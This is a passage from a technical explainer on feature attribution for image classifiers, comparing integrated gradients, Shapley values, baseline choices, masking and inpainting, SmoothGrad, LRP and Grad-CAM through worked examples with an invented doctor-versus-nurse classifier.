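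For the function $x_1 x_2$, the contributions of the two features depend on the shape of the path. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the contribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, these areas are 1/3 and 2/3, although the features are interchangeable. The straight line gives 1/2 each, and so does the Shapley value, because it averages the two paths along the edges of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that such averages satisfy their axioms, so their uniqueness claim covers only methods that use a single path.

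*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that even that narrower claim has a gap. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. If one pixel is brighter than another in the photograph, the axiom places no restriction on the path for that pair. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when the values match and curved otherwise, and it satisfies the axiom as worded. They concede that their example is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line because of it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a more practical example, a path that adapts to the network to reduce noise, and proves that it preserves symmetry.

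Lerma and Lucas also correct the proof of completeness. The 2017 proof assumes that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. A curve called the Cantor staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0. Lerma and Lucas instead require that the output never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that the gradient exist almost everywhere on the path itself. Common networks meet the first requirement. Even the simple max network with a coat and a stethoscope can fail the second, because the two values are equal all along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and max has no gradient where they are equal.

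Software returns an answer anyway. If a programmer writes max as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is common, the coat gets 0 and the stethoscope gets 1. A smooth approximation to ReLU gives 1/2 each. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) studies approximations of this kind.

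The most serious gap concerns Friedman's theorem, which is about sharing the cost of a project among people who each demand something from it. Lundstrom and colleagues note that in this setting, extra demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for a network. Short sleeves may lower the "doctor" score, and completeness then requires negative contributions. The theorem would support a version of the claim about path methods that covers only paths where each feature moves steadily towards its final value, and averages of such paths. Without the two conditions, that version is false.

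A path that doubles back provides a counterexample. For $x_1 x_2$, one such path goes anticlockwise around the whole square from (0, 0), then along the bottom and up the right side to (1, 1). The contributions are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which sum to 1, as completeness requires. The method also satisfies linearity and sensitivity (b), but it gives $x_1$ a negative contribution even though the function never decreases as $x_1$ increases.

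Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative contribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their image values never lowers the output. The theorem then holds for smooth functions, and they extend it to a broad class of networks with ReLU and max layers.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out the straight line by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions not depend on a feature's units or zero point. A temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, and a pixel should get the same credit whether its values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. This excludes Lerma and Lucas's curved path, whose shape depends on the pixel values. Among methods that use one steadily advancing path, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

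Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness without considering only single-path methods, but this requires stronger axioms. One is proportionality, which requires contributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), the total is 64, which integrated gradients divides into 16 and 48, and the Shapley value into 19 and 45. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put different sums into the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning. They doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

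The repaired theorems are sound, but the disagreement over methods becomes a disagreement over axioms. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### Is completeness desirable?

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats completeness as part of the task. Dividing the whole difference in score among the features means that the parts have to add up to that difference. The objection is that attribution may not be a matter of dividing the whole difference.

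*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, in general, no attribution map can satisfy both completeness and a property called weak dependence on the input. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and apply one linear formula in each. Under weak dependence, the map depends only on which region the image falls in, so all images in a region have the same map.

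A small function illustrates the conflict:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$$

Wherever $x_1$ is above 1, the slopes are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 1.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (6, 4) at the input (4, 4). The ranking of the features reverses, although the same linear formula applies at both inputs. These numbers correctly show where the output came from, since at (1.5, 1.5) the $x_1$ part of the formula supplies 1 and the $x_2$ part supplies 1.5. The reversal looks like a defect if we want to know which feature the output is more sensitive to.

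Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, propose keeping both properties by choosing a baseline in the same linear region as the image. With (3, 3) as the baseline, the contributions at (4, 4) are 2 and 1, matching the slopes. But they also ask for a baseline whose scores are close to those of the image. Under completeness, the contributions then sum to almost zero, so they can't explain why a photograph of a doctor scores higher than an image with no doctor in it.

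The max and min networks showed that a complete method can assign identical shares to two networks that respond in opposite ways when the coat disappears. This limit extends beyond that example, and there is now an impossibility theorem for methods that are both complete and linear.

### From sharing costs to explaining decisions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether rules for dividing money fairly have much to do with explanation. They begin with additivity, the game-theory counterpart of linearity, which the uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on. They object that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and quote a textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient". This criticism is weaker for classifiers, because people do add and subtract class scores, for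 example by subtracting the "nurse" score from the "doctor" score.

Products are harder to divide. Kumar and colleagues show that if the output is the product of several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, even if one is much larger than the others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn raise a related objection using $x_1^{100} x_2$. When both features equal 2 and the baseline is zero, the Shapley value divides the output equally, while integrated gradients divides it 100 to 1, matching the number of times each feature appears in the product. But Kumar and colleagues' criticism also applies to integrated gradients, which divides the plain product $x_1 x_2$ equally at any input, even (10, 0.1), when the baseline is (0, 0).

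People may also read a contribution as advice. Kumar and colleagues take the function $2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the Shapley value for someone with $x = 1$ is 2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, but the function peaks at $x = 1$. The contribution correctly accounts for the difference from the average but doesn't indicate what to change.

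Kumar and colleagues also base an objection on research into how people explain things. In one example, a beetle has two mutations, either of which is enough to make it grow long wings at a certain temperature. People prefer to cite the temperature, because the long wings would not have grown without it, whereas one mutation would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues argue that splitting the credit among all three conflicts with this preference. The conflict seems milder than they suggest, because the temperature still gets the most credit. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley value is 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation.

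*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further, arguing that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for features irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Suppose the max network gets a picture with a coat but no stethoscope. The coat guarantees an output of 1, so the missing stethoscope is irrelevant. But if each item is present in half of all pictures, independently of the other, the missing stethoscope has a Shapley value of −1/8 and the coat has a value of 3/8.

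The −1/8 is defensible because learning that there is no stethoscope, before we know about the coat, lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. The Shapley value includes that effect because it averages over every order of learning the features, whereas relevance depends on what guarantees the final answer. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly argues that all combinations of players are acceptable in a game, but an explanation should disregard some combinations of features. It concludes that the Shapley approach is fundamentally flawed, which follows only if an explanation has to identify what guarantees the decision. Readers who do interpret Shapley values that way can be seriously misled when a relevant feature gets zero and an irrelevant one doesn't.

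The shares also depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues consider a feature that is an exact copy of another. In the min network, the coat and the stethoscope each get 1/2. If we list the stethoscope twice and use SHAP's definition of $v$, under which knowing either copy is as good as knowing both, the coat's share rises to 2/3 and each copy gets 1/6. In the max network, the same change lowers the coat's share from 1/2 to 1/3, though neither network's decisions have changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that when one feature always accompanies a sensitive one, two fairness auditors who list different features will report different numbers for the same model.

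SHAP's definition can give credit to a feature that the network never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function $y^2$ and a dataset in which $x = 5$ occurs only in a very rare example, where $y$ is also 5. Knowing that $x = 5$ is then enough to predict the output of 25. The average output is about 2.5, so $x$ and $y$ each get half of the remaining 22.5, although the function doesn't depend on $x$. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model didn't use seven of its ten features, yet all seven received non-zero attributions under this definition. When they replaced absent features with baseline values instead, all seven got zero.

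If a classifier ignored hairstyle but hairstyle was correlated with white coats in its data, SHAP's definition could make it look as if the classifier used hair. Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers welcome this indirect credit because it can expose a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race. Using baseline values avoids crediting unused features, but it requires running the network on combinations of pixel values that may never occur in real data. The network's output on those combinations may have little to do with how it treats real pictures.

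## What counts as an absent pixel

A photograph can't have an empty pixel, so an attribution measures the effect of an object, such as a stethoscope, relative to the colours that replace it. Different replacement colours can give different attributions for the same network and photograph.

### White coats and black hair

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x_i'$, the difference between its value in the photograph and its value in the baseline. If the two values are equal, the pixel gets no credit, however strongly the score depends on it. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel of a pure white coat gets

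$$(1 - 1) \times \text{average gradient} = 0$$

against a white baseline, and a pixel of pure black hair gets

$$(0 - 0) \times \text{average gradient} = 0$$

against a black one.

Consider an invented network that uses only the brightness of the coat, $c$, and the brightness of the hair, $h$:

$$S_{\text{doctor}} = 2c - 2h$$

This score weights whiteness in the coat and blackness in the hair equally. A doctor with a pure white coat and pure black hair has $c = 1$ and $h = 0$, which gives a score of 2. The gradient is 2 for $c$ and −2 for $h$ everywhere, so against a baseline $(c', h')$ the coat's attribution is $2(1 - c')$ and the hair's is $2h'$.

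| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Credit to the coat | Credit to the hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All white (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black coat, white hair (0, 1) | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but the network seems to rely only on the coat with a black baseline and only on the hair with a white one. Someone testing whether a classifier uses clothing or physical appearance could therefore get either result by choosing the baseline colour. In real photographs, coats have shadows and hair has highlights, so the region that matches the baseline gets less credit rather than none.

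The same problem arises with skin. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a skin pixel with a value of 0.8 four times as much credit as one with a value of 0.2, if their average gradients are equal. A set of maps could therefore show more credit on light faces than on dark ones, or on blond hair than on black, even if the network uses them in the same way. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) reports this effect in photographs with altered brightness or saturation. With a black baseline, integrated gradients failed to highlight a boat's dark hull and the dark top of a boot.

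Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, tested baselines of different single colours on Inception V4, a convolutional network. Pixels of the baseline's colour got no credit even when they belonged to the object, so a black baseline left out the black parts of a killer whale. This follows from defining black as "missing". Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical parallel in which 0 stands for a missing blood sugar reading. A real reading of 0 would then get no credit, although that level would be fatal.

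Shapley values computed with a black baseline and methods that cover regions with a black patch also miss any contribution from black pixels, because replacing a black pixel with another black pixel changes nothing. Grad-CAM uses no baseline image, so this error can't explain its maps for the doctor and nurse classifier.

One possible solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to give every pixel the value farthest from its own. Sturmfels and colleagues call this the maximum distance baseline. No pixel matches its baseline value, but the resulting image looks like a harsh photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the original. In the table, using this baseline means comparing the doctor with a white-haired person in a black coat, which is a real comparison but has little to do with absence.

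### Grey, blur, noise and other photographs

The mean colour of the ImageNet photographs is a grey with red, green and blue values of about 0.49, 0.46 and 0.41. A baseline of this colour gives black and white pixels factors of similar size, but gives mid-tones close to the grey, including some skin tones, factors near zero. Software often subtracts the mean colour before a picture enters the network, so a baseline of zeros may be grey rather than black. The "zero image" that Agarwal and Nguyen use in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* is grey for this reason. If a paper reports only a "zero baseline", readers can't tell which colour was used.

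If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps the broad colours but loses the detail, the attribution map shows how much the fine detail added to the score. The middle of a plain white coat stays white after blurring, so it gets almost no attribution, while a stethoscope or a strand of hair can get a lot. Blurring may also remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each of 2,000 photographs, and the classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 32%. Attributions against such a baseline leave out whatever the broad colours contributed. Choi and colleagues add that a network trained partly on blurred pictures can be as confident about the blurred copy as about the original.

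Random noise has no single colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and create scattered blind spots. Averaging the attributions over many draws mostly removes these. The photograph is still being compared with images whose neighbouring pixels are unrelated, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Choi and colleagues found that, on noisy photographs, a noise baseline gave very uneven credit to adjacent pixels of the same object.

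Expected gradients uses real pictures from the training data as baselines and averages the results. It shows what raises the score above that of a typical training picture, so the result depends on what is typical. Suppose the coat region in the invented network's training pictures has an average brightness of 0.9 and the hair region has an average of 0.3. The coat gets 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 and the hair gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, although the network responds to both equally. The coat gets less credit because white clothing is common in the training pictures. Using only pictures of nurses as baselines would give a different result, closer to an explanation of "doctor rather than nurse".

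Expected gradients takes more computing time because it needs more samples for its contributions to add up to the right total with the same accuracy. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also finds a systematic error in the method, which often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. This may be because backgrounds differ so much between photographs that their pixels rarely match.

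### Black squares and jigsaw puzzles

When a method covers part of a photograph, the network may respond to the shape of the cover. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's answers. The network recognised a flatworm in one uncovered photograph, but with some squares blacked out it answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were covered.

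When Jain and colleagues covered a random half of each picture in a sample of 10,000 photographs, the network's answers shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter covered, the changed answers had little to do with the picture. If the score for a class such as "flatworm" fell, an attribution method that works by covering regions would credit those regions with the fall, even if the pattern of squares caused it. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

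LIME hides random sets of regions in an image by filling them with a replacement colour, then fits a linear model to the network's outputs. One study made LIME maps with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, two maps of the same photograph agreed only slightly better than random maps would.

Part of that disagreement may come from LIME's random sampling, since Agarwal and Nguyen found that its maps change with the random seed alone. But they trace much of this instability to the grey patches. In 100,000 partly greyed pictures that LIME generated from 200 photographs, the classifier's top answer was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom) about 20.5% of the time. The probability of the correct class was often near zero whichever regions LIME hid, so the linear model had little to fit except noise.

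Vision transformers allow cleaner removal, because they can process an image with patches left out altogether instead of painted over. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, its answer stayed "flatworm" or changed to a related one, "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise shows pictures that a transformer classifies correctly with patches removed but that a ResNet-50 gets wrong when the same patches are masked. LIME maps for the transformer necessarily stop varying with the replacement colour, since there is none, so the better evidence for this method is that the transformer's answers stayed related to the picture.

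Blacking out patches can mislead a transformer if the patches stay in the input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer fine-tuned on brain scans that correctly classified a whole scan as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution based on such masks would count those patches as evidence of a tumour.

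Convolutional networks such as VGG-16 can't leave patches out, because their filters need an unbroken grid. Jain and colleagues instead retrained the ResNet with half of the squares blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. But the maps then explain the retrained network. If we retrained the doctor and nurse classifier this way, it might rely more or less on hair than the original did.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network's weights alone and correct its output. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a masked picture, they replace it with

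$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

and fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer on the masked picture matches the network's answer on the whole one. A network with two classes needs only six numbers. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this often did as well as retraining or better. But the correction aims for an unchanged answer even when the mask has hidden the tumour. The measure of success has a similar weakness, since it compares how often each class comes up on masked and on whole pictures. A method could get those frequencies right and still give the wrong score to many individual pictures.

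### Filling the gap with something plausible

A generative inpainter is a network that fills a hole in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen built one into three attribution methods, including LIME. For a photograph of a freight car, one classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. When LIME greyed out parts of the background, the probability fell to 0.003, although the car was still there. When the inpainter filled the same parts, the probability was 0.898.

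They also slid a square patch of 53 by 53 pixels across 1,000 photographs. When the patch lay outside the box around the object, filling it with grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and inpainting it changed the probability by 0.04. Some of that 0.04 may be a real effect of hiding the background, since classifiers do use backgrounds.

To compare ways of removing an object, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes. A classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% on the originals to 26.4% with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one, 8.9% with an inpainted background and 4.4% with noise. The bird's outline stayed visible in every version except the inpainted one. They take the 8.9% as a sign that inpainting removes evidence well, though noise lowered accuracy further. Noise may do so partly because a bird-shaped patch of it looks like nothing in the training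 data, so these figures reflect both how much evidence was removed and how unusual the altered picture looks.

Inpainting shows how the score would change if a region held something typical of its surroundings. This fails when the surroundings are enough to predict what the region held. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, consider a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If we remove some of the snow, the inpainter paints more snow, the score hardly changes, and the method doesn't identify the snow as responsible. If we remove the dog, the inpainter paints snow there too, which adds to the evidence the network uses.

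If we cut a man's face out of a photograph and leave his hair, neck and clothes, a good inpainter will probably paint another man's face. The network's score for "doctor" might then stay the same, and a network that depends on male faces would appear not to. The inpainter would have to ignore the rest of the picture to avoid this, and the result would no longer be plausible.

An inpainter's output also depends on its training data. The one Agarwal and Nguyen used could fill in the background where a bird had been removed, but when they removed the background and kept the bird, it added feathers and beaks to the new scenery. An attribution computed from such images would partly reflect the inpainter's mistakes.

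### Baselines made from the network

A picture that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence for a network. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, gave VGG19 an all-black image. Equal probabilities across its 1,000 classes would be 0.001 each, but the network assigned 0.076 to "matchstick", 0.057 to "nematode" and 0.03 to "digital clock".

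Lerma and Lucas then adjusted the black image, using the same kind of procedure that trains a network, until no class had a probability above 0.0036. The result still looked black, with pixel values between −5 and 5.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the maps for the one photograph they tested barely changed. So a baseline can be made nearly neutral for the network without visibly changing its colour. Integrated gradients would still give pure black hair almost no credit, because its factor against this image would be at most about 0.02.

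Picard and colleagues compared existing baselines by how much they lower the class scores and by how far they move the network's internal representation from that of the nearest training image. None did well on both measures, and the baselines that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. Their alternative is an image optimised so that every input to the network's last layer is zero. The optimisation keeps some statistics of natural photographs, and the resulting image differs greatly from one network to another. In their tests, it gave a better compromise between the two measures than the existing baselines.

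Choi and colleagues derive a baseline from both the photograph and the network. They first change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the photograph, so that it partly "unlearns" the photograph. Then they return to the original network and alter the photograph until the output matches what the changed network gave for the unaltered photograph. The altered photograph is the baseline, and it stays close to the original because the procedure fixes the total size of the alteration.

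They also measured whether confidence rises steadily from baseline to photograph, on a scale where 1 means it never falls. For a VGG-16, the average was 0.94 with their baseline and 0.69 with standard integrated gradients. A steady rise is useful but unsurprising here, because their baseline is made by lowering the network's confidence near the photograph. Pixels that the procedure barely alters also have their attribution multiplied by a small factor, so the map partly reflects where the network's output was easiest to change.

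These proposals differ on whether all images should share one baseline. Picard and colleagues argue that they should, because a baseline made from a photograph still holds information about that photograph. Their map explains a score relative to an image that activates nothing in the second-to-last layer. Choi and colleagues want a different baseline for each image, because a distant baseline produces an erratic path. Their map explains why the network's confidence is higher for this photograph than for a slightly different one.

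Both also make networks harder to compare. The biased doctor-nurse classifier and its retrained version would each have their own baseline. If the credit moved from the face to the coat after retraining, some of that shift could come from the change of baseline.

### Is there a right baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues hold that most deep networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral. They advise users to check that the baseline's score is near zero, so that they can read the pixels' contributions as shares of the output. Researchers who derive baselines from the network also want a neutral prediction, but doubt that black or any other fixed colour will produce one.

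The check needs adjusting when there are only two classes. The probabilities of "doctor" and "nurse" must sum to 1, so they can't both be near zero, and the nearest equivalent is a baseline with equal scores for both. More seriously, more than one image can be neutral. The black, white and grey baselines in the table all have a score of exactly 0, yet they produce three different attributions for the coat and the hair. Many images also meet the stricter condition that Picard and colleagues impose, because there are many ways to choose 150,528 pixel values that make all 4,096 inputs to VGG-16's last layer zero.

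Sarpong and Commey argue instead that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a study should report its baseline along with its map. They list three meanings of absence: a single fixed baseline, an average over many baselines, and SHAP's average over the values that fit the features still present. The two averages give the same result in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are. Sturmfels and colleagues similarly treat each baseline they compare as an assumption about what it means for information to be missing, and they don't name a best one.

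The case for reporting the baseline seems stronger, because the right choice depends on what we want to know, and that can't be found in the network's weights. Given an image of a coat, one person may want to compare it with a plain shirt and another with a nurse's tunic. Some baselines are still better than others. A patch that makes the network classify a flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle is a poor stand-in for absence on any view, and tests on the network can rule such patches out. Faithfulness measures that delete pixels also need replacement values, so they can't settle the choice independently. When Picard and colleagues used a test of this kind to compare more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, the ranking depended heavily on which of 11 baselines they used.

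Comparing clothing with hair or skin requires at least two attributions, one with a dark baseline and one with a light baseline. If the coat gets more credit than the hair with a black baseline but less with a white one, neither map shows which the network relies on more.

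## The main methods and the question each answers

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide a score into shares. Many other attribution methods measure something else, so their maps of one photograph can differ even when every map is correct. To compare them, imagine a photograph of a woman with long hair, a white coat and a stethoscope. An invented network computes its scores from whether the coat ($C$), the stethoscope ($T$) and the hair ($H$) are visible (1) or hidden (0):

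$$s_{\text{doctor}} = 2\max(C, T) - H \qquad\qquad s_{\text{nurse}} = 2H$$

With everything visible, the scores are 1 for "doctor" and 2 for "nurse", so the network calls her a nurse, with a probability of 73%. If her hair were hidden, the scores would be 2 for "doctor" and 0 for "nurse", and the network would call her a doctor. The coat and the stethoscope both count towards "doctor", but either one is enough.

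### Gradients and SmoothGrad

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, and each colour value is given the absolute size of its gradient. The map has the same resolution as the image, but it measures only sensitivity to small changes.

In the invented network, the max passes the gradient back only to its larger input. If the coat matches its pattern slightly better than the stethoscope matches its own, the stethoscope gets a gradient of zero, even though it would be enough for the full score by itself. The hair would be bright on the "doctor" map even though it lowers the score.

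Gradient maps of real photographs also look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced this to gradients that fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to make $n$ copies of the picture, add different random noise to each, compute a gradient map $M_c$ for each copy and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

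*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that the sharpest maps came from noise with a spread $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. Making a map from fifty noisy copies of an image takes fifty times as much computation as making one gradient map.

The averaging can recover some credit that the plain gradient misses. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 1.2$ is zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. At $x = 2$, almost no copies fall below 1, so SmoothGrad also gives almost zero.

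*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the network's prediction. That seems too strong. With enough noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy versions of the picture. That gradient is smooth, but it describes the averaged function and not the network's score at the original picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) more mildly calls SmoothGrad slightly less precise as a local attribution. It also describes the maps as closer to what people expect, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

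Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also makes the maps cleaner, and that adding it both during training and when computing the map works best. Part of the speckle is therefore a property of the network, so a method that removes it from the map hides some of the network's actual behavior.

### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit's amount is divided among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one supplied. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse one version, the ε-rule. If unit $i$ supplies $z_{ji}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer (its value times the connecting weight), then unit $i$ gets

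$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{ji'} + b_j$$

where $r_j$ is the amount already assigned to unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant that the network learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a "doctor" score of 4 is the sum of 3 from a coat unit, 2 from a stethoscope unit and −1 from a hair unit. These contributions are the units' shares. Now suppose the coat unit's value is 6, with 4 from one pixel and 2 from another. The rule splits the unit's share of 3 in the same proportion, so the pixels get 2 and 1. The result is a signed share for each pixel, and it takes about as much computation as one gradient. The shares add up to the score only if the constants $b_j$ are zero, because otherwise the constants receive part of it.

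Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same numbers in this example. The coat unit contributes half its value to the score, so its gradient is 0.5, and multiplying that by the 4 and the 2 gives 2 and 1 again. Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule always equals the gradient multiplied by the input when ReLU is the network's only non-linear function. On such a network, the ε-rule therefore also gives no credit to black pixels and can miss pixels that matter when the score has levelled off. LRP has other rules that this proof does not cover.

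Multiplying by the input still changes the meaning of the map. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments that grow into a total of

$$1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose one investment returns 1.05 dollars for each dollar put in, and a second returns 10. The gradient is larger for the second, so the next dollar would earn more there. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. The gradient is useful for deciding what to change, while multiplying it by the amount invested helps explain where the total came from.

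Guided backpropagation, from 2014, alters the backward pass differently. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU that output zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks it at any ReLU where the signal is negative. This produces crisp pictures of outlines and textures, but the values are no longer the gradient of the score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly identical maps for both classes. For the woman in the white coat, the "doctor" and "nurse" maps would probably both trace her hair, collar and stethoscope, so comparing them wouldn't show why one score was higher.

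### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) only works on networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^k$, each with $Z$ cells, and the network averages each map and adds up the averages with a weight $w_k^c$ for each class. The order of the sums doesn't matter, so

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Bigr)$$

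The bracket on the right is the map's value at cell $(i, j)$. The class score is exactly the average of these values, so each cell contributes a true share of the score.

Class activation mapping (CAM) needs global average pooling where VGG-16 has fully connected layers, so the network has to be rebuilt before CAM can be used. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the rebuilt version had an error rate of 33.4% on ImageNet, compared with 30.4% for the original. The map would also explain the rebuilt network rather than the original.

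Grad-CAM avoids rebuilding by using gradients in place of the weights. For each feature map, it averages the gradient of the class score over all the cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2:

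$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix} - 0.2\begin{bmatrix}0 & 0\\ 3 & 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\\ -0.6 & -0.2\end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

Only the top right cell remains highlighted. On a network that already has the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except that it scales the map by a constant and sets negative cells to zero.

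The method takes little compute, with one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it has two weaknesses, both visible in this example. The weight of 0.5 might be the average of the gradients 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. If the 0.9 belongs to the top right cell, the only place where the pattern occurs, then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 would describe that cell's effect better than the 1 on the map. Outside networks of the CAM type, the cells therefore show where the network found patterns that, on average, push the score up. Their values aren't shares of the score and don't measure how far it would fall without those cells.

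The other weakness is the removal of negative cells. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps located objects less well without this step. In the invented network, the hair has a negative effect on "doctor", so it disappears from the "doctor" map, which shows only evidence from objects. The "nurse" map would show the hair. Someone who looked only at the "doctor" map to find out why this woman wasn't labeled "doctor" would miss the reason.

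The "nurse" map also has to be fine enough to be useful. VGG-16's 14-by-14 grid has one value for each 16-by-16-pixel cell, so if the stethoscope's tube is 5 pixels wide and runs beside the collar in the same cell, the map can't distinguish them. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by blending neighbouring cells, which makes the map look smooth but adds no information. Each value in the last convolutional layer also depends on an area of 196 by 196 pixels, far larger than the cell itself, so a cell on the collar may be bright partly because of the hair above it.

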